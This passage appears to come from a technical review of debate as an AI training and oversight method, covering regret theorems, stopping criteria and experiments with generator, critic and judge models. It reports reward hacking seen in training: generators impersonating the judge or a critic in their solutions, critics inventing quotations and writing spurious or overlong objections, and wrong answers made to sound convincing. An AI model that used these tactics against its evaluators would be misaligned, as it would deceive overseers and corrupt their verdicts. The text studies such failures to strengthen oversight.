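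Their Claim 7 bounds the number of wrong answers by the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The proposer's regret is the number of rounds it loses. The responder's regret is the number of rounds it loses but could have won. It could not have won a round in which the proposer gave the correct answer with an argument that no reply could overturn. Exactly one debater loses each round, and the responder can always win when the answer is wrong, so each wrong answer adds one to either the proposer's or the responder's regret.

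For example, suppose the proposer loses 20 of 1,000 rounds and the responder loses the other 980, of which 950 were impossible to win. The regrets are 20 and 30, so at most 50 answers were wrong. But engineers see only the 20 and the 980. To find out how many rounds the responder could have won, they would need to know the best possible replies, which is also the difficulty with the payoff test.

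Theorem 9 shows that wrong answers can persist if each debater only minimises its own worst-case losses. The example has one yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. The strong argument makes the judge give the correct verdict whatever the responder says, and the weak one makes the judge adopt the responder's answer. In the worst case, the responder loses every round, so every strategy is equally good by this standard, including always agreeing with the proposer. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. The responder agrees, the proposer wins, and neither has a reason to change. Over T rounds, the debate therefore produces at least T/4 wrong answers in expectation, while the proposer expects to lose at most 1.5 rounds. If the responder always disagrees instead, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

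A responder trained on its own reward would have an incentive to disagree, since disagreeing would win immediately. So the theorem shows that the worst-case standard is too weak, but it doesn't predict what reinforcement learning would do. Still, a responder that never tries disagreeing could produce the same result, and the proposer's perfect record would look like successful training.

Theorem 10 compares opposing debaters with cooperating ones. In its example, the judge's first verdict on one question reveals the correct answer, so cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. A proposer that minimises its worst-case regret may keep guessing on that question forever and be wrong half the time, because other questions already force its worst-case regret up to T/2 and guessing on this one doesn't raise it. Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to study cooperative training. However,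 a proposer that remembered the answer would also minimise its worst-case regret, so the example doesn't show that opposing debaters can't learn.

The results on wrong verdicts also apply to cooperating debaters. Suppose debaters could learn a class of judging rules with at most D mistakes if every verdict were right. Theorem 12 shows that for some classes, k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to kD. Theorem 13 gives a matching upper limit, since its randomised method makes at most 16kD mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes when k is large.

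The proof of Theorem 12 uses 4D arguments, at most one of which can reveal that the correct answer is yes. When the debaters find that argument, the judge wrongly says no up to k times, so they have to try every argument more than k times before they can rule it out. With D = 10 and k = 100, about 1,000 of the answers in 4,000 rounds are expected to be wrong, or a quarter, even though at most 2.5% of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

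These wrong verdicts come at the worst possible moments. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgement to average out during training and are mainly concerned about systematic ones. Another example by Lechner and colleagues shows that errors must be random in direction as well as in timing to average out. In a third of the rounds, chosen at random, the verdict is faulty and always favours the wrong answer. In the remaining rounds, the verdict favours the correct answer three quarters of the time. Each answer therefore wins half of the verdicts, so the debaters learn nothing about which is correct, and half of their answers are wrong however long they train. With no faulty verdicts, the expected number of mistakes by the same debaters would be less than nine in total.

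## When to stop debate training: the experiments

The main experiments on debate training measure how often the trained model's answers are right, not how close the debaters come to equilibrium. They use questions whose answers the experimenters know but keep out of the training rewards.

Kenton and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The model writes a solution as the generator and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic, reasoning privately before it writes in each role. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decides whether the final answer is correct. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of held-out problems correctly. The generator's accuracy starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it.

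The generator's reward r is the share of the judge's eight votes that it wins, and the critic earns 1 − r. For comparison, the team also trained a generator that faced the judge without a critic, and another that earned its reward by matching the true answers. Their highest accuracies on held-out problems were:

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
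| Judge alone | 3 | 0.726 | 0.717 |
| Debate | 4 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.773 | 0.759 |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-only peak, but note that this is overconfident because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent. The 45% is also uncertain because the figure for true answers comes from a single run.

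The team found each run's peak by picking the step with the highest held-out accuracy, which requires known answers. Comparing runs at their peaks helps the judge-only runs most, because their accuracy falls afterward while the debate runs stay close to theirs. Debate's advantage is therefore larger than two percentage points for engineers who can't measure accuracy and train for too long.

### Stopping without an answer key

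Let p be the share of problems that the generator gets right, a₁ the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and a₀ the share of incorrect ones. The generator's average reward is then

r = a₀ + p(a₁ − a₀)

The generator can raise its reward by solving more problems or by getting the judge to accept more wrong solutions. Suppose that at first it solves 70% of problems (p = 0.7), and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions (a₁ = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (a₀ = 0.3). The reward is then 0.72. Later the generator has learned to make wrong solutions sound convincing, with p = 0.6, a₁ = 0.98 and a₀ = 0.9. Its reward is now about 0.95, although it solves fewer problems. Engineers who waited for the reward to level off would keep one of the worst checkpoints.

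Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and about 0 if they are no better than chance. The coefficient fell steadily in the judge-only runs and stayed stable for much longer under debate. But calculating it also requires the true answers.

The right stopping point depends on the setup, so the number of steps that works for mathematics may not work elsewhere. Using only 20% of the training problems sped up the whole process, including the reward hacking. A weaker judge also led to faster hacking. Pairing that judge with a generator instructed to give wrong answers slowed the hacking, because the generator first had to learn to ignore the instruction.

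Some warning signs are visible without an answer key. The judge-only generator began to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Anyone reading the transcripts would have noticed that something was wrong, but could not have told which checkpoint had been the most accurate.

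As in task-setting, a small held-out set of expert-checked answers would help more. Five hundred answers would be enough to detect a collapse but not to locate the peak precisely. For open-ended research or questions of taste, experts may not agree on even 500 answers.

The timing is less critical with debate because accuracy levelled off instead of falling when training ran too long. The experiments tested only competition mathematics, with one pair of models and runs of this length.

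### Whether both sides had stopped learning

Kenton and colleagues ran their cross-play test on a debate run with a 100-word limit on critiques to see when learning stopped. They used opponents saved 5% of the run earlier and later. Later generators won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed generator until about 25%. Held-out accuracy also levelled off around the 40% point, and they saw no clear cycling.

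These matches compare only checkpoints that are close together. If the debaters drifted slowly around a long cycle, neighbouring checkpoints would still score almost the same against each other. The critic's early plateau is also ambiguous, since the critic may have found the best available objections or merely stopped finding new ones.

A further experiment gives some insight into the critic's plateau. The team froze a set of solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained a critic on them using the true answers. The critic learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The model can therefore learn to recognise errors that it struggles to explain to the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes are noisy or because the judge rarely changes its mind.

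### Keeping the critic from winning every debate

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long texts by writing more and more, and it won on almost all problems. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

The reward formula suggests why. The generator's incentive to solve problems is a₁ − a₀. If the critic can get nearly every solution rejected, both shares are close to 0, so the generator earns almost nothing extra for a correct solution.

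Exploitability would not reveal this problem, because every generator has an exploitability of 0 if some critic can defeat every possible solution. The same is true of a solver that faces impossible problems.

The team restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, without limiting the critic's private reasoning. Accuracy was similar with all three limits. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the debate. Short critiques also have a drawback, because a subtle error can take more than 100 words to explain.

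The team also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep the two roles stable. Only about half of each batch trains the generator, so debate took longer to peak. Engineers who copy a step count from a single-player run might therefore stop debate training too early.

Even with the limits, the critics didn't become honest. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. They pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Training produced the same behaviour whether the prompt told the critic to put the truth first or to make the strongest case against the solution. Kenton and colleagues accept some bad-faith criticism because they would deploy only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

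Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and Kenton and colleagues compare it with their own. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Both can happen at once if, for example, the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. It then rejects most correct solutions, but the generator still gets more reward for being right.

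Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, a smaller model than Kenton and colleagues used, on an easier benchmark that it had largely mastered before training. The judge was also highly accurate from the start. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own experiment used more capable models and updated all of the trained model's weights.

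The comparison involves too many differences to show which one mattered. A more capable model is not enough to prevent the problem, since the Gemini critic also exploited its judge until the team limited its critiques.

### Weaker judges and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. They compared three formats: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal by the generator. Each added turn kept the judge reliable for longer and improved the generator's accuracy. With the rebuttal, the weak judge produced almost the same accuracy as the standard judge did with only a critique. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

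The weak judge's reliability declined much faster than the standard judge's when both saw only a solution and a critique. Adding a critic therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy stays stable, and engineers who change the judge need to check this again.

The transcripts were worse than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Against the weak judge, the critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. The extra turn still helped the judge, which paid more attention to the mathematics.

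The team also tested whether the starting point mattered by instructing the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy began much lower but reached a similar peak, because training taught it to ignore the instruction. This is mild evidence against the worry that training gets stuck near its starting point. But a critic instructed to mislead the weak judge kept inventing errors throughout training, so its final policy depended on its instructions.

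### What the penalties do to an equilibrium claim

Without penalties, the players' rewards have a fixed total, which is harmless. Penalties change this total because a player who breaks a rule loses reward that no other player gains. The author of an overlong critique or rebuttal loses reward in proportion to the excess length. If a player's private reasoning has an invalid format, the player receives −1 instead of any other reward. A solution without a properly marked final answer also gets a negative reward instead of its usual one.

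| What happens | Generator | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rules | r | 1 − r | 1 |
| The critic loses 0.2 for length | r | 0.8 − r | 0.8 |
| The critic's reasoning has an invalid format | r | −1 | r − 1 |
| The generator's reasoning has an invalid format | −1 | 1 − r | −r |
| Both have an invalid format | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The total can therefore vary by at least 3, while the judge's votes are worth between 0 and 1. With this much variation, the Δ bound for games that are almost constant-sum gives no useful guarantee. Freezing a generator that always follows the rules doesn't help enough, because a critic that uses an invalid format can still lower the total by up to 2.

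The guarantee for separable penalties doesn't strictly apply either, because it requires each player's penalty to depend only on that player's own policy. The critic writes after reading the solution, and a complicated solution may lead to a longer critique. The generator can therefore influence the critic's penalty.

A narrower guarantee is still possible. If the generator and the critic both always respect the word limit and the format, they are playing a constant-sum game. If the generator's exploitability within that game is small, no such critic can lower its payoff much. But this guarantee doesn't cover critiques over the word limit, which won almost every debate in the preliminary runs.

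Engineers could keep the total constant by cutting off a critique at the word limit instead of penalizing the critic, and by counting a malformed response as a lost debate, with 0 for the player who wrote it and 1 for the opponent. But the cut might remove the critique's most important sentence, or a generator with a wrong solution might win because of the critic's formatting error.

Shared weights weaken the equilibrium claim in a different way. Suppose the generator's payoff is x + y and the critic's is the negative of this, where the generator's behaviour sets x, the critic's sets y, and both lie between −1 and 1. With separate weights, training would raise x to 1 and lower y to −1, which is the equilibrium. If a single weight sets both x and y, the generator's update pushes it up and the critic's pushes it down by the same amount, so the weight never changes. At x = y = 0, each player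 could gain 1 by changing alone, so the duality gap is 2.

A real model has billions of weights and receives different instructions for each role, so updates are unlikely to cancel out so completely. Researchers who measured the conflict in red-teaming with shared weights found that it was small. Still, a plateau with shared weights doesn't by itself establish even a local equilibrium. To test for one, engineers can copy the weights at the plateau and train one role while keeping the other fixed. Kenton and colleagues claim only that the two roles may have stopped improving.

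Rewards that match a theorem's assumptions may also not be enough. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, tested prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning on long texts and questions with checkable answers. Guan and Hou carefully aligned the rewards with the theory, but they describe their results as a study of misaligned incentives.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

If a fixed critic worked as well as one that trains, engineers could avoid most of these difficulties, because training would become an ordinary single-player problem with a better judge. The evidence on whether a fixed critic works as well is mixed.

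The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this problem in 2026 without training any models. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker judge model estimated the probability that the solution was correct. They imitated a better-trained critic by picking the most damaging of several critiques, and a better-trained generator by picking the solution that the judge rated most likely to be correct after such criticism.

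On programming problems and formal proofs in Lean, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised that score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic counteracted this. But picking the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of a random one, made almost no difference to accuracy on average. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs.

Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that it is essential to train the critic alongside the generator, because in their preliminary experiments debate against a frozen critic did no better than training on the judge alone. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning applies more optimisation than best-of-n sampling. Unlike best-of-n sampling, it can gradually find a new style of wrong answer that a fixed critic never detects, and then use it on every question.

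Neither result is conclusive. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments cover only 28 questions, and the group says its method can't detect small benefits from a better critic. On five of ten programming questions, optimising the critic did help, because the stronger critiques contained a working counterexample. One incorrect program had a 59% chance of winning against a weak critique and no chance against the strongest. On another question, even the strongest critique contained no counterexample, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

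The critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, again without training them. The judge labelled an answer correct or incorrect after reading either a debate or only its author's defence. Debate improved the labels for three pairs and had no clear effect for the other two.

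In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This increases a₁ − a₀, the generator's incentive to be right. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A later version, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

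Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before using debate. Engineers who train debaters should repeat the check at later checkpoints, because training can change the critic's ability and how carefully the judge reads. In the Gemini experiments, the weakened judge's responses became shorter over training in every format.

### A stable accuracy curve is not a bound on exploitability

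None of these experiments trained a new critic to defeat a frozen, fully trained generator. Kenton and colleagues came closest by training a critic on frozen solutions, but the solutions were from a different model, and the critic was rewarded for reaching the truth instead of winning. Arcadia Alignment sampled stronger critiques without training a critic, and Elasky and colleagues did not train any models.

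An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), has the same gap. It trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. Each debater defended an assigned answer, and the judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The final model won 67% of its debates against an average checkpoint, compared with 31% for the model before self-play. These win rates come from a tournament among checkpoints that included no trained exploiter. Training ended after two rounds, although the results suggested that more training would improve accuracy further.

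Arnesen and colleagues also tested for judge hacking without an answer key. They had a second judge, which had played no part in training, evaluate the same checkpoints. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. A falling correlation would be a reason to stop training, but a high one is less informative because two judges can share weaknesses.

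The accuracy curve shows how often the generator was right at each checkpoint. It doesn't measure the effect of critiques that the self-play critic never tried, so a stable curve doesn't bound exploitability. At debate's peak, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong. A better critic might have exposed some of them and helped the generator improve.

Engineers can look for such critiques cheaply because the critic writes after seeing the solution. Its best response is simply the most damaging critique of each solution, so the generator's worst-case payoff is the average, over questions and solutions s, of

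min_c r(s, c)

where c ranges over all critiques that the rules allow. Evaluators can sample 50 critiques of each solution and keep the one that leaves the generator with the fewest votes. If all players follow the rules, the drop in r from its self-play level is a lower bound on the duality gap. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on roughly 52,500 model calls. At the same price per call, one solution and 50 critiques would cost about 50 cents, plus the cost of judging.

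The judge has to vote again on each selected critique, because a weak critique can be selected by luck. Suppose all 50 critiques are equally weak and each vote has a 75% chance of going to the generator. With eight votes per critique, there is about a 75% chance that the generator gets three votes or fewer on at least one critique.

Evaluators should also train a new critic against the frozen generator to find critiques that sampling misses. Checking a sample of the answers for correctness would then help them decide what to do next. If the new critic wins mainly against wrong solutions, the old one was missing errors, and further training with a better critic could improve accuracy. If it wins just as often against correct solutions, it has probably found a weakness in the judge, and the engineers should fix the judge or the rules before they continue training.
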